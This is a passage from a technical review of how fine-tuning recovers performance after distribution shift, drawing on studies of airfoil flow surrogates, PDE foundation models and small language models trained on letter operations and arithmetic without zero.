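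In 2019, Hanneke and Kpotufe proposed a more general way to relate source error to target error in classification, the transfer exponent ρ. A classifier's excess error is the amount by which its error exceeds that of the best classifier of the same type. If its excess error on the source is ε, its excess error on the target is guaranteed to be at most about ε^(1/ρ). When ρ = 1, this bound shrinks in proportion to the source excess error. When ρ = 2, reducing the source excess error to 0.01 guarantees only that the target excess error is at most about 0.1.

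When labels have no noise, n source examples are worth roughly n^(1/ρ) target examples in the worst case. A million source examples are worth about a million target examples at ρ = 1, a thousand at ρ = 2 and a hundred at ρ = 3. Shabanzadeh and colleagues note that label noise also affects the relative value of the two kinds of data. The exponent can differ by direction, so transfer from A to B can be easier than from B to A. Error bounds that use it avoid the fixed penalty in total variation bounds, which remains however much source data a model has. But the exponent describes the worst classifier of the chosen type, and calculating it requires knowing more about both distributions than a practitioner usually does.

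### When both datasets beat either one

Using both the source and target datasets can make the error fall at a faster rate, not just shrink it by a constant factor. Shabanzadeh and colleagues studied ridge regression on the source, followed by fine-tuning on the target with a penalty on distance from the source-trained weights. In their setting, the correct weights are the same for both datasets, but the variance of the inputs along the kth direction falls as k^−a in the source and k^−b in the target. If b exceeds a by more than 1, and the amount of source data lies within a certain range, the error falls faster with both datasets than with either alone.

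In their main simulation, a = 2 and b = 6. With n target examples and n^0.75 source examples, their formulas give an error proportional to n^−0.94 with both datasets, n^−0.88 with the target alone and n^−0.75 with the source alone. Multiplying n by 100 would divide the error by about 75, 57 and 32, respectively.

This range of source data fits few-shot fine-tuning poorly, because it requires fewer source examples than target examples. When b exceeds a by more than 1 and there are at least as many source examples as target examples, source data alone give the best possible rate. A few target examples can then reduce the error only by a constant factor, though that factor might be large enough to matter.

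In the range where combining the datasets helps most, a suitable amount of regularization during pre-training depends only on the source data, so a developer could pre-train one model and reuse it for many targets, adjusting only the fine-tuning.

In another experiment, GPT-2, a small language model, was pre-trained on educational web pages and fine-tuned on Python. With a fixed amount of source text, fine-tuning gave a lower loss than training from scratch when Python data was scarce, but training from scratch gradually caught up. When the source text grew along with the Python data, the fine-tuned model's loss could fall faster than that of either alternative. That advantage weakened with several passes through the Python data, so it depends partly on how long fine-tuning continues.

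### Large shifts that are easy to correct

Distance alone may not determine how hard it is to adapt to a new task. Kratsios, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *When is Fine-Tuning Scalable?*, studied a very small transformer that divides its input space into a grid of cells and groups cells that have the same answer. One of their illustrations is an 8-by-8 grid with 64 cells but only four shades of grey. If a new task keeps the groups and changes the shades, fine-tuning has to change four numbers instead of 64, no matter how much the shades change.

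The band-gap result may have a similar explanation, if the distant method mostly raised all the values. Such a change would make the measured shift large, but a network might need only a few examples to learn it.

Kratsios and colleagues state that their result is about how many numbers need retraining, not how many target examples are needed. Fewer unknown numbers usually require fewer examples, but the theorem doesn't establish how many fewer. It also assumes that the new task shares the groups and relies on a specially designed training procedure, so it doesn't show that ordinary fine-tuning would find the simple correction.

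### What linear models leave out

Linear theory leaves out extrapolation, its most important omission for the Poisson experiment. A linear model with the correct features and enough varied source data learns weights that are right everywhere, so a pure covariate shift causes no loss in performance. Linear theory therefore explains errors from directions that are rare in the source data, but not the Poisson network's extrapolation errors, which could persist even with unlimited source data.

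Linear regression with fixed features has only one best setting of the weights once there are more examples than features. The starting point then stops mattering, so pre-training neither helps nor harms. Linear regression therefore can't reproduce the ossification that Hernandez and colleagues reported, in which small fine-tuned models never caught up with models trained from scratch. In a network with several layers, training can end at different weights depending on where it started.

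The δ² calculation also keeps the features fixed, while fine-tuning a deep network changes them. Tahir and colleagues study multi-layer linear networks, which do learn features but can represent only linear relationships, however many layers they have. Their simulations with nonlinear networks gave a qualitatively similar picture of when pre-training helps, which is some reason to trust the general conditions. The specific numbers, such as a threshold of 1.27σ², apply only to the linear model.

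## Shifts in shape and in physics

The Poisson experiment changed one coefficient, and the linear model described a shift by a single distance. Engineers who reuse a pre-trained network often change several things at once, such as the shape of a wing, the material or the equations. In most experiments of this kind, fine-tuning still recovers much of the lost accuracy, with diminishing returns. But its advantage over training from scratch is often much smaller than in the Poisson experiment, and in one case it disappears.

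### A new family of wings

In their airflow study, Pochinapeddi and colleagues pre-trained a network on 254,909 simulated flows around conventional airfoils. The first target consists of flows around natural-laminar-flow airfoils, whose shapes keep the air near the surface moving in smooth layers over much of the wing. Its simulations still treat that air as turbulent from almost the front edge, as the source simulations do. The second target uses the same new airfoils and adds a model of where smooth flow turns turbulent. Because the second shift includes the first plus this change, we can call it larger without choosing a distance measure.

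The flow conditions have the same ranges in all three datasets. Speeds run from 0.10 to 0.85 times the speed of sound, and wing angles from −2° to 6°. The Reynolds number, which compares the flow's momentum with its viscosity, runs from 1 million to 10 million. So none of the lost accuracy can come from flow conditions outside their training ranges, whereas values outside the training range were the only source of loss in the Poisson experiment.

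The researchers also kept all simulations of a given airfoil in the same set (training, validation or test). Otherwise a network could train on an airfoil at one speed and be tested on it at another, which is much easier than predicting the flow around a new shape.

The pre-trained network's average lift error was 0.0266 on unfamiliar conventional airfoils. On the new family it was 0.495, about 19 times as large, and 0.330 with the transition model, about 12 times as large. Predicting zero lift for every wing would have been nearly as accurate. The network handled unfamiliar shapes from the old family well, so the loss of accuracy comes from something about the new family.

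The shapes may not be the only change the network has to adjust to. The target simulations use 304 grid points around each airfoil, and the source simulations use 292. Some of the zero-shot error could come from the new grid, which a network might learn to handle from very few examples. Both targets use the same grid, so the grid can't explain the differences between them.

### What 1,000 examples recover

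| | New shapes | New shapes and transition model |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot lift error | 0.495 | 0.330 |
| Fine-tuned on 1,000 examples | 0.0377 | 0.0457 |
| From scratch on 1,000 examples | 0.0529 | 0.0571 |
| Fine-tuned on all target data | 0.0262 | 0.0287 |
| From scratch on all target data | 0.0266 | 0.0300 |
| Sample-efficiency gain at 1,000 | 3.25 (3.16–3.38) | 2.58 (2.35–2.81) |
| Sample-efficiency gain at 5,000 | 1.56 (1.52–1.60) | 1.86 (1.73–2.03) |
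| Sample-efficiency gain at 10,000 | 1.37 (1.18–1.47) | 1.70 (1.58–1.81) |

The ranges in brackets cover three random choices of target examples. The last gain on the second target covers only two, because with the third choice the control never matched the fine-tuned network, even with all the target data.

With the error on all target data as the reference, 1,000 examples give a recovered fraction of 98% on the first target and 94% on the second. These figures overstate the recovery because the zero-shot error is so large that almost any trained network appears to close most of the gap. The remaining error is 44% and 59% above what the network reaches with all the data. The control, which had no pre-training, would score 94% and 91% on the same scale with 1,000 examples.

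The pre-trained weights still made fine-tuning more sample-efficient, so a network can make useless predictions on a new target and still be a good starting point for learning it.

At 1,000 examples, recovery is slower on the second target, which has the larger shift. The error is about 13% of the average lift, compared with 7% on the first target, and the recovered fraction and the gain are both lower. By 5,000 examples, the gain is higher on the second target. With all the data, the control nearly catches up on the first target but stays slightly behind on the second. Adding the transition model probably makes the target harder, so the control takes longer to catch up and the smaller advantage lasts longer.

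At 1,000 examples, the gains differ by about 0.68. The 95% interval for the difference in a new run of the study is 0.03 to 1.25, so the difference is probably real but could be close to zero. To estimate this interval, Pochinapeddi and colleagues repeatedly picked one of the three sets of training examples, resampled the test airfoils, and recalculated both gains. They resampled whole airfoils because each one appears in about thirteen test simulations, which are not independent. The order of the gains is the same for three other quantities the network predicts, including surface pressure, where the gains are 5.3 and 3.7. For the reversal at 5,000 examples, the only evidence about uncertainty is that the ranges in the table don't overlap.

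The random starting weights also affect the error, mainly the control's. Across three starts on the first target, the control's error ranged from 0.054 to 0.068 and the fine-tuned network's from 0.036 to 0.039. The main results use the start that gave the control its lowest error on each target, so they probably understate the average benefit of pre-training.

### More shapes or more flight conditions

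An engineer with 1,000 new simulations to run can cover about thirteen flight conditions for each of roughly 80 airfoils, or about one condition for each of 851 airfoils. The results in the table use the first option. Using 851 airfoils instead reduced the fine-tuned network's error by about 9% on both targets, so it is the better choice for this number of simulations.

A wider choice of shapes also raised the sample-efficiency gain on the first target from 3.3 to 4.0 (range 3.58 to 4.36). On the second target, it barely changed, from 2.6 to 2.7 (range 2.28 to 3.37). Pochinapeddi and colleagues suggest that pre-training had already covered the flight conditions, so new examples helped most when they supplied new shapes. With the transition model, pre-training also left out part of the physics, and a wider choice of shapes doesn't replace that missing training.

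This explanation is plausible, but there is little evidence that the targets differ. If breadth had raised the second gain by the same proportion as the first, the second gain would have been about 3.2, which is within the observed range.

The result also depends on how the advantage is measured. For one of the three sets of examples, the study lists both networks' errors under both options. On the first target, the control's error was 1.39 times the fine-tuned network's with depth and 1.38 times with breadth. On the second, the ratios were 1.27 and 1.25. Breadth therefore helped both networks about equally. The gain on the first target can still rise if the control's recovery curve is flatter under breadth, because the control then needs more extra examples to close the same gap. A flatter curve would make sense, since breadth has used more than 95% of the available airfoils by 10,000 examples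 and has few new shapes left to add.

Simulating each airfoil under more flight conditions also helps. Fine-tuning on 10,000 simulations of 777 airfoils gave errors 15% and 23% lower than fine-tuning on 1,000 simulations of 851 airfoils. The number of shapes was similar, so the improvement came from the extra conditions, which required ten times as many simulations.

### New equations and new materials

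Some researchers have tested pre-trained networks on equations absent from the source data. Herde, Raonić and colleagues, in *POSEIDON* (2024), pre-trained a transformer, Poseidon, on 77,840 simulations of two fluid equations. They then fine-tuned it on 15 targets. Six used the same equations with very different data, and nine used other equations, including equations for waves and for steady states like the one in the Poisson experiment.

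Poseidon needed a median of 20 examples to match a Fourier neural operator trained on 1,024. That is about 50 times fewer, but the two networks have different architectures, so some of the reduction could come from Poseidon's design rather than from pre-training.

The recovered fraction also can't be calculated for the nine new equations. For those targets, the researchers replaced the network's input and output layers with randomly initialized ones. The network can't make meaningful predictions until those layers are trained, so there is no zero-shot error from which to measure recovery.

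Poseidon and MORPH were both pre-trained mostly on fluids. Rautela and colleagues fine-tuned them on solids under extreme loads. In one dataset, an explosive sends a shock wave through layers of metal and polymer. In the other, cracks spread through tungsten. Each network had to predict the last frame of a simulation from the first. The solutions contain abrupt jumps at shock fronts and cracks, while most of the pre-training data vary more smoothly.

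Every recovery curve fell as the number of simulations grew. Pre-training helped Poseidon on both datasets, mainly when there were few simulations. It helped MORPH less on the shock data, and the benefit faded with more simulations. On the fracture data, pre-training hurt MORPH throughout the range from 4,000 to 64,000 simulations.

The researchers call their peak transfer gain of about 2 modest. But that gain is a ratio of squared errors, equivalent to a ratio of about 1.41 in unsquared errors. In the airflow study, the corresponding ratio for the flow field at 1,000 examples was 1.43, and the sample-efficiency gain was 4.5. In the best case, pre-training may therefore help about as much with shocks and fracture as with new wings, though we can't be sure without knowing the sample-efficiency gain for these data.

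On the shock data, the choice of network mattered more than pre-training. MORPH trained from scratch beat the fine-tuned Poseidon at every amount of data tested. The input format may be part of the reason. MORPH could use the density images on their original 1,120-by-400 grid. Poseidon accepts four fields on a 128-by-128 grid, so the researchers shrank each image and copied it into all four slots, which had held density, two velocities and pressure during pre-training.

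An earlier test of MORPH gives some idea of how far its pre-training carries over. In *MORPH* (2026), the paper that introduced the model, many of the same researchers pre-trained a version on a single two-dimensional flow and applied it zero-shot to six other fluid datasets. They measured how much of the gap between an untrained network and one trained on the target this version closed:

(E_untrained − E_zero-shot) / (E_untrained − E_trained)

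The result was positive on all six, highest for compressible flows and lower for turbulence, magnetized fluids and gas collapsing under its own gravity. Transfer seems to weaken as the physics becomes less similar, although this similarity is a judgement rather than a measured distance. Fracture is further still from the source, since it doesn't involve a fluid.

Nobody has tested why pre-training hurt MORPH on fracture but helped Poseidon. The pre-training tasks may explain the difference, because MORPH learned to predict the next time step, while Poseidon learned to predict any later time from any earlier one, which is closer to the fracture task of predicting the last frame from the first. MORPH's size may also matter. The version used here had only 7 million weights and was fine-tuned on thousands of target simulations, and Hernandez and colleagues found that pre-training hurt small language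 models when target data were plentiful. The learning rate may also have contributed, since it was ten times higher for fracture than for shocks, and a high rate can erase useful pre-trained features.

### A complete recovery in a more turbulent fluid

Recovery was most complete after a change in viscosity. *Efficient Generative Transformer Operators for Million-Point PDEs* (Koupaï, Le Boudec and Gallinari, 2025) trained a model called ECHO on a swirling two-dimensional fluid, then applied it to a less viscous and more turbulent one. The relative error was 0.117 within the training range and 0.339 on the new fluid before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on a small set of new simulations reduced the error on the new fluid to 0.112. The recovered fraction is 102%, relative to the error within the training range.

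Some of that improvement may come from specializing in one task rather than from adapting to the change in viscosity. Before fine-tuning, ECHO could forecast a flow, reconstruct its past and fill in missing frames, but the researchers fine-tuned it only on forecasting, the task they then tested. The same specialization might have reduced the error on the original fluid too, which would make 0.117 too lenient a baseline. Fine-tuning the model to forecast the original fluid would test this.

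The size of the shift is also uncertain. The new simulations had lower viscosity and different initial conditions, and the paper gives two conflicting ranges for the training viscosities. The description of this test gives 0.0001 to 0.001, which borders the target range of 0.00001 to 0.0001. The description of the dataset gives 0.001 to 0.01, which would leave a tenfold gap. The paper doesn't report the number of fine-tuning simulations or include a control trained from scratch, so this result adds little to what we know about the speed of recovery.

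### When predictions become the next inputs

To simulate a process over time, a network usually predicts a short step and then uses that prediction as its next input. This is called a rollout. Small errors make later inputs drift away from the data the network was fine-tuned on. A network can therefore recover well on the target in a short test and still fail in a long simulation.

Park, Koric and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Local Accuracy*, tested four fine-tuned models and two networks trained from scratch on seven datasets. At least one fine-tuned model beat both from-scratch networks in 26 of 30 combinations of dataset and number of training simulations over a short rollout, and in 21 of 24 over the full rollout. The comparison somewhat favours fine-tuning, because it takes the best of four fine-tuned models and the best of only two from-scratch networks. The models also differ in architecture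 and size, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of pre-training.

Some of the differences are large. On a dataset of reacting and diffusing chemicals, the largest pre-trained model, Walrus, had a short-rollout error of 0.10 after fine-tuning on one simulation, compared with 0.21 for a Fourier neural operator trained from scratch on 64. Walrus's error fell to 0.058, 0.035 and 0.026 with 4, 16 and 64 simulations, showing the usual diminishing returns. Each simulation contains 101 frames, so even one provides many training examples.

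Long rollouts were much less accurate than short ones. Errors were larger over the full rollout than over the short one in 140 of 144 cases, and the median ratio of full to short error was about 2. On the benchmark's main measure, predicting the field's average everywhere would give an error of about 1. Errors were below 1 in 104 of the 144 cases over the short rollout, but in only 53 over the full one.

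The full-rollout error exceeded 10 in 12 cases, and in one it reached about a trillion. All 12 came from two of the fine-tuned models, GPhyT and DPOT. The error of the networks trained from scratch never rose above 3.2. An advantage in short tests therefore doesn't rule out such failures over a full rollout. These results don't show that pre-training causes the failures, since Walrus and Poseidon avoided them.

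The Fourier neural operator trained from scratch was also much more accurate than the fine-tuned models on flow past a cylinder. With 64 training simulations, its full-rollout error was 0.015, while the best fine-tuned model's was 0.50. The difference was small in the short rollout, where its error was 0.0043 and the best fine-tuned model's was 0.0054.

Two features of the benchmark make it hard to relate these results to the size of a shift. For four of the datasets, including the cylinder, Park and colleagues fine-tuned on intermediate Reynolds numbers and tested on the lowest and highest, so the results reflect both performance on an unseen distribution and recovery on the target. DPOT's pre-training data came partly from the same public collections as two of the other datasets, so those two may barely be shifted for DPOT.

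### Measuring a shift between designs

No single coefficient gives the size of a shift that involves shapes or materials. Setinek, Galletti and colleagues (2025), in *SIMSHIFT*, tried to measure such shifts in four industrial problems: hot rolling of metal, sheet-metal forming, electric motors and heatsinks. For each, they defined an easy, a medium and a hard shift along the design parameter that experts considered most important.

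They note that the change in a parameter can be a misleading guide to how hard a shift is for a network, so they also compared the solutions. They used a distance based on how well a classifier can tell source solutions from target solutions, which is 0 if the classifier can only guess and 2 if it is always right.

| Shift | Electric motor | Sheet-metal forming | Heatsink | Hot rolling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
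| Easy | 0.211 | 0.622 | 0.765 | 1.470 |
| Medium | 0.314 | 0.929 | 1.767 | 1.765 |
| Hard | 0.421 | 1.123 | 1.995 | 1.787 |

Within each problem, the distance increases from easy to hard. The labels are hard to compare across problems, since the hard shift for motors is smaller than the easy shift for heatsinks. Like total variation, the distance can hardly rise further once the two sets are almost perfectly separate, as in the hard heatsink shift. Calculating it also requires solutions from the target, which an engineer hopes to avoid generating.

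Setinek and colleagues tested methods that use target inputs without their solutions, and did not measure recovery through fine-tuning. These methods train a network to represent source and target inputs in similar ways while it learns from the source solutions. This suits engineering, where the dimensions and materials of a new design are easy to list but simulating it takes a lot of computation. The models and adaptation methods behaved much the same when two parameters shifted at once as when only one did. Fine-tuning the same networks on a few solved target examples would show whether these distances predict how fast performance recovers.

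### Why the results differ

| Study | What changes | Fine-tuned model compared with | Advantage of fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subramanian and colleagues | One coefficient | Same network from scratch | Over 100 times fewer examples, at 64 examples |
| Pochinapeddi and colleagues | Shapes, then also physics | Same network from scratch | 3.3 and 2.6 times fewer examples, at 1,000 examples |
| Rautela and colleagues | Materials and equations | Same network from scratch | Squared error up to 2 times lower, but higher for MORPH on fracture |
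| Herde and colleagues | Data or equations | A different network from scratch | About 50 times fewer examples, at 20 examples |
| Park and colleagues | Varies by model and dataset | Two different networks from scratch | Lower error in 26 of 30 short tests |

The largest and smallest savings in examples come from different parts of the recovery curve. Subramanian and colleagues' figure is for 64 fine-tuning examples, while the airflow figures are for 1,000, and the gain usually shrinks as examples are added. As a rough correction, we can extend the airflow gains back to 64 examples at the rate they fell between 1,000 and 5,000, which gives gains of about 11 on the new shapes and 5 with the transition model. These are long extrapolations, but they suggest that the number of examples explains only part of the difference.

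The kind of shift probably explains some of the rest. The best evidence comes from within the airflow study, where adding the transition model cut the gain at 1,000 examples by about a fifth with the same network, source data and flow conditions. Comparisons between studies are weaker evidence because all of these change together. For example, the Fourier neural operator suits the Poisson equation unusually well, which could account for some of its large saving.

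Broad pre-training doesn't reliably improve transfer. MORPH was pre-trained on six kinds of simulation in one, two and three dimensions, and Poseidon on only two fluid equations in two dimensions, yet on fracture only Poseidon benefited from pre-training. Walrus, which was pre-trained on 19 kinds of physical system, had the lowest error in 19 of the 30 short tests, but it is also the largest model, with 1.3 billion weights. Separating the effect of breadth from that of model size would require pre-training the same network on a narrow and a broad collection of equally many examples.

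Another difference between the studies is that Subramanian and colleagues chose a learning rate for each number of examples, while Pochinapeddi and colleagues used one rate for both fine-tuning and training from scratch. In the Poisson experiment, a smaller rate suited fine-tuning better when examples were few. If the same is true for the new wings, a smaller rate would have raised the gains there above 3.3 and 2.6.

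## Language models under constructed shifts

Subramanian and colleagues could set the size of each shift because they generated all the training data themselves. Researchers can rarely do this with large language models, which train on trillions of words that developers seldom publish. A model that solves an apparently new problem may have been trained on the same problem. If it fails and a few examples fix the failure, we can't tell how far the target was from the source.

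Some researchers avoid this problem by controlling what a smaller model learns from. They train it on an artificial language, remove a topic from its training text, or teach it facts about invented people. In these experiments too, a few examples often recover a lot of performance, but researchers disagree about what the quick recovery shows.

### Two operations on strings of letters

For the letter puzzles mentioned earlier, Zhao and colleagues trained transformers from random weights on short strings of letters and two operations. F1 replaces each letter with the one 13 places later in the alphabet, returning to A after Z. F2 moves the first letter to the end. Given APPL and the instruction to apply F1 and then F2, the model must write the intermediate string NCCY and then the answer CCYN. Writing out steps before an answer is called chain-of-thought reasoning, and the researchers tested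 whether a model can do it for instructions unlike those in its training data.

| Level of shift | Training instructions | Test instruction | Exact match | Edit distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | F1 F1 | F1 F1 | 100% | 0 |
| New combination | F2 F2, F1 F2, F2 F1 | F1 F1 | 0.01% | 0.13 |
| Partly new | F1 F2 | F1 F1 | 0% | 0.17 |
| Fully new | F2 F2 | F1 F1 | 0% | 0.30 |

The result for the fully new level is weak evidence about reasoning. The symbol F1 never occurs in that training set, so the model has no way to learn what it means, and a person in the same position would fail too. The "partly new" label is misleading. Zhao and colleagues define this level as including an operation absent from training, but F1 was in the training data, always as the first step, and only its use as the second step was new.

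The new combination is the most informative case, because the model had practised F1 as both a first and a second step. According to Zhao and colleagues, its intermediate steps were right and its answers wrong because it copied the most similar sequence from training, F1 followed by F2. Even the 0.01% seems to be coincidence. For a string such as ANAN, applying F2 at the second step gives the same answer as applying F1. This is true of 26 of the 456,976 possible four-letter strings, or 0.006%, which rounds to 0.01%.

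The training data may have led to this mistake. Whenever F1 came first, F2 came second, so a network that learned "after F1, always apply F2" would have made no errors in training. With only three combinations, the data did little to favor the general rule of reading the second symbol.

Adding a third operation, F3, which reverses the string, gave slightly better results. Models trained on three of the four combinations of F2 and F3 got 7% or 9% of the full outputs right on the fourth. A model that always applied the wrong second operation would still be right by coincidence on about 4% of strings, so these models may have occasionally recombined the operations correctly.

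### Recovery from about 70 examples

Zhao and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on a share of the unseen data. A share of 0.00015 was generally enough for rapid recovery, and recovery was faster when the new instructions were closer to the training data. If the share refers to all possible four-letter strings, it comes to about 69 examples. The same share would be less than one example for two-letter strings and about 46,000 for six-letter strings.

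Sixty-nine examples cover a tiny part of the possible inputs, so the fine-tuned model can't have succeeded by memorizing individual strings and must have learned something that applies to new strings under the same instruction. The examples contain 276 letters, enough to show what F1 does to each letter of the alphabet about ten times. The experiment compares levels of shift and doesn't compare pre-trained weights with random ones, so it doesn't show how much the earlier training contributed.

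Recovery was more limited when the letters changed instead of the instructions. Zhao and colleagues tested strings that rearranged familiar letters, and measured the shift by the number of edits between training and test strings. Accuracy rose quickly after fine-tuning on examples close to the test strings, but levelled off at a low value when the examples were three edits away. The accuracy of answers and intermediate steps also rose at different rates, so a model could learn to give the right answer before it learned the right steps.

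They also propose a score for the size of a shift, which adds a penalty for each letter in an unfamiliar position, each new operation, and a new combination. Like the mean distance calculated earlier for the Poisson targets, the score counts only what is in the target and missing from the source. But it gives the same value to the "new combination" and "partly new" tests above, because it ignores how many other combinations the model practised.

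A theorem in the paper states that the chance of success falls exponentially once the score passes a threshold. The proof assumes that each new element multiplies the chance of success by a fixed factor, which comes close to assuming the exponential fall itself. The threshold is never above zero, so the theorem doesn't identify a safe amount of novelty.

### Shifts in length

Models trained only on four-letter strings got no outputs exactly right on strings of two, three, five or six letters. Their errors were larger when the length changed more, with edit distances of 0.38, 0.22, 0.18 and 0.33 respectively. The models tended to produce outputs of the length they were trained on. For example, given IGLLQ, one model produced TYYV instead of TYYDV.

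Grouping training strings into longer segments and cutting these at a maximum length helped, probably because the model then saw text of varying lengths instead of just one. Padding every string to the same total length with blank symbols did not help.

Much larger models also failed when the number of steps changed. Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned two publicly available models, LLaMA3-8B and Qwen3-14B, on two-step instructions until they made no errors. Both models scored 0% on one-step instructions, even though these are simpler. On three-step instructions they scored 0% and 0.26%, respectively.

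### Adding zero to arithmetic

In *Nothing from Something* (June 2026), Zeng, Griffiths and Lake asked whether a model trained on arithmetic without zero can work out how zero behaves. They trained models on 10,000 problems such as 4+9−8+8=13, each adding or subtracting two to four single-digit numbers. No problem contained zero as a number or had zero as its answer. The symbol 0 appeared only as the last digit of answers such as 10 and 20.

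Some models first learned English from web text. Zeng and colleagues had removed documents with mathematical symbols from that text and converted most numerals to words, so these models had little exposure to written sums. The word "zero" presumably remained, so the models may have learned something about the idea of zero without the arithmetic.

None of the models trained on problems without zero could solve problems with it, whether or not they had first been trained on English. Two larger public models, each with a billion weights, also failed. These two had certainly been trained on ordinary arithmetic already, so the researchers replaced the digits and signs with new symbols, whose meanings the models had to learn from the training problems.

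The researchers then mixed between 1 and 1,024 problems containing zero into the 10,000 arithmetic problems. With 64 zero problems in the mix, a 124-million-weight model that had already learned English answered more than 60% of new zero problems correctly, and with 1,024 it answered more than 90%. The model learned the zero problems alongside the others, rather than through few-shot fine-tuning after arithmetic training.

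The same network without English pre-training served as a from-scratch control. Zeng and colleagues estimated that the pre-trained network needed 48.5% fewer zero problems than the control to reach the same accuracy (95% interval 41.2% to 55.9%), a sample-efficiency gain of about 1.9. They used much the same interpolation as the airflow study.

They interpret the saving as a sign that language helps a model form new mathematical concepts. That may be right, but the pre-trained network also fit the ordinary problems better, so pre-training could have helped it learn arithmetic in general rather than zero in particular. Repeating the comparison with another missing digit, such as 5, would help distinguish these explanations.

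The researchers also left out each of the other digits in turn, but did not vary the number of added examples. Without examples, models handled missing digits in the middle of the range best and 0, 1 and 9 worst. In one run without 5, the model mostly treated 5 as a neighbouring digit. When the answer should have been 5, it wrote 6 in 52% of its errors and 4 in the other 48%.

Zero has only one neighbouring digit, 1. In about nine out of ten errors on problems containing a zero, the model answered as if the zero were a 3, 4 or 5. So it seems to have treated the unfamiliar digit as a typical one, much as the image networks discussed earlier gave a constant guess for unfamiliar inputs.

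### A patch or a missing combination?

Zhao and colleagues call fine-tuning "a patch, not a panacea". In their interpretation, the models match patterns from training, and fine-tuning only adds one more. Alternatively, the models may have already learned reusable parts, such as each operation on its own, but not how to combine them. Recovery would then be fast because there was little left to learn.

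Fast recovery on the target fits both readings. So does faster recovery for nearer shifts, because a nearer target shares more patterns with the source and also more parts. The readings do make different predictions about two other measurements:

- If fine-tuning only adds patterns, practice on some combinations should do little for others. If the parts are reusable, accuracy should also rise on combinations that never appear in fine-tuning.
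- If the parts matter, a model that lacks one of them should recover more slowly from the same target examples.

*Understanding the Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* (Liang, Yuan and Zhou, 2026) provides evidence on the first prediction. Liang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on five operations, such as reversing or rotating a string of symbols, and tested it on longer chains of operations. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

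| Fine-tuned on | Intermediate steps written out | 3 steps | 5 steps | 7 steps | 9 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-step chains | Yes | 91.8 | 63.1 | 36.3 | 22.3 |
| Three-step chains | Yes | 99.3 | 95.7 | 88.9 | 79.3 |
| One-step chains | No | 10.9 | 7.0 | 2.7 | 0.7 |
| Three-step chains | No | 75.9 | 30.2 | 11.0 | 5.1 |

A model fine-tuned on three-step chains also did well on nine-step chains, provided it wrote out the steps. In another test, one operation appeared only on its own during fine-tuning, but accuracy on nine-step chains was still between 67% and 87%, depending on the operation. These results are hard to explain if fine-tuning teaches only the specific patterns in the examples.

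The model still combined the parts imperfectly, making more errors per step on longer chains. If the error rate per step had stayed constant, accuracy of 99.3% at three steps would have fallen to about 98% at nine, but it fell to 79%. Liang and colleagues also found that average accuracy on seven-step chains fell from 85% to 68% when the model no longer wrote out the remaining operations and the current string in full.

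By contrast, Qwen3-14B, a larger model from the same family, got only 0.01% of new combinations right in Zhao and colleagues' test. Differences in the training data may explain the gap. Liang and colleagues used five operations with meaningful names and a few thousand examples, while Zhao and colleagues used two operations with arbitrary labels and about three million examples, counting repeats. Training for so long on so few patterns could have made the larger model less able to handle new combinations. Qwen3-4B may also have learned to reverse strings from its original training text, whose contents are unknown.

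The best evidence for the second prediction comes from Cheng, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite*. They invented biographies and taught a 1.5-billion-weight model to recall facts from training and, separately, to use facts supplied with the question. The target questions required both skills. For example, the supplied text might name a newspaper's chief editor, while the model had to recall the editor's business partner.

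Models with both skills did not combine them reliably at first. They answered 35% of the combined questions correctly on familiar sequences of relations such as "business partner, then occupation". But training on just 50 combined examples improved them considerably with each of three training methods. With 12,800 of the 181,000 combined examples, or about 7%, they roughly matched a model that had trained on all of them without first learning the skills separately.

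When Cheng and colleagues left out either skill, 12,800 combined examples no longer produced much generalization. The reusable-parts reading predicts this, but the test used reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, so it isn't direct evidence about ordinary fine-tuning. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) reports a similar dependence, also for reinforcement learning. Skills transferred to a new context only if the pre-training data included some examples of that context, and about 1% of the data was enough.

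Other results from Cheng and colleagues fit the patch reading better. A model fine-tuned directly on all the combined questions answered 90% of questions correctly when the sequence of relations was familiar, but only 18% when a question involved a relation absent from the training questions. Further supervised fine-tuning of the model that had already learned both skills also helped much more on familiar sequences than on unseen relations. Skills learned earlier can therefore allow fast recovery on the target without giving the model a method that works everywhere.

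The zero experiment is harder to interpret. Accuracy kept rising up to 1,024 examples, though a handful might have been enough if the model needed only to learn that adding zero changes nothing. Perhaps these networks had learned separate facts about each digit rather than a general idea of number that could include a new digit.

In *Is chain-of-thought AI reasoning a mirage?*, Goedecke objects that the network in Zhao and colleagues' experiments, with roughly 600,000 weights, is too small to show how reasoning models behave. He also argues that applying a fixed list of operations is computation rather than reasoning, since the model never has to choose between approaches or abandon a wrong one. He adds that people also do worse outside their own field. These are good reasons not to draw broad conclusions about reasoning, but they matter less for recovery, which we can measure whether or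 not a task requires reasoning.

Zhao and colleagues' revised version, published in July 2026, partly answers the objection about size. It covers networks with 62,000 to 3 billion weights trained from scratch, as well as the fine-tuned models with 8 and 14 billion. Larger networks did better near the training data but still failed on larger shifts. The other studies here used models with at most 4 billion weights, and none tested a current frontier model, so their results don't show how many examples such a model would need.

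A more direct test of the two readings would use small networks trained from scratch, so that the source data are fully known. Researchers would train one network on every operation separately and another on all but one of the operations. They would then fine-tune both on the same 70 or so examples of a few combinations, and test them on those combinations and on others absent from fine-tuning.

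## Feature distortion and the choice of weights to update

A model can fit its fine-tuning examples perfectly and still get worse on other inputs. Kumar and colleagues explain this with a theory of feature distortion, which describes how the weights of a very simple network change during fine-tuning. The theory concerns unseen distributions, but the same mechanism could also cause errors on the target distribution when examples are few. The theory also suggests that updating some of the weights can work better than updating all of them.

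### Old features and a new head

The network in the theory has only two layers, a linear feature extractor B and a head v, so the features of an input x are Bx. Pre-training has supplied good features, but the head starts from zero or random values because the task is new.

Full fine-tuning can then go wrong as follows:

1. A training step on an example x changes B in proportion to the error, to v and to x. The features of another input u change in proportion to x·u, so they stay the same if u is perpendicular to x. Fine-tuning therefore changes the features only in directions that the examples span.
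2. Meanwhile, the head learns to give the right answers from the changed features.
3. An input in any other direction keeps its old features, but the head no longer fits them.

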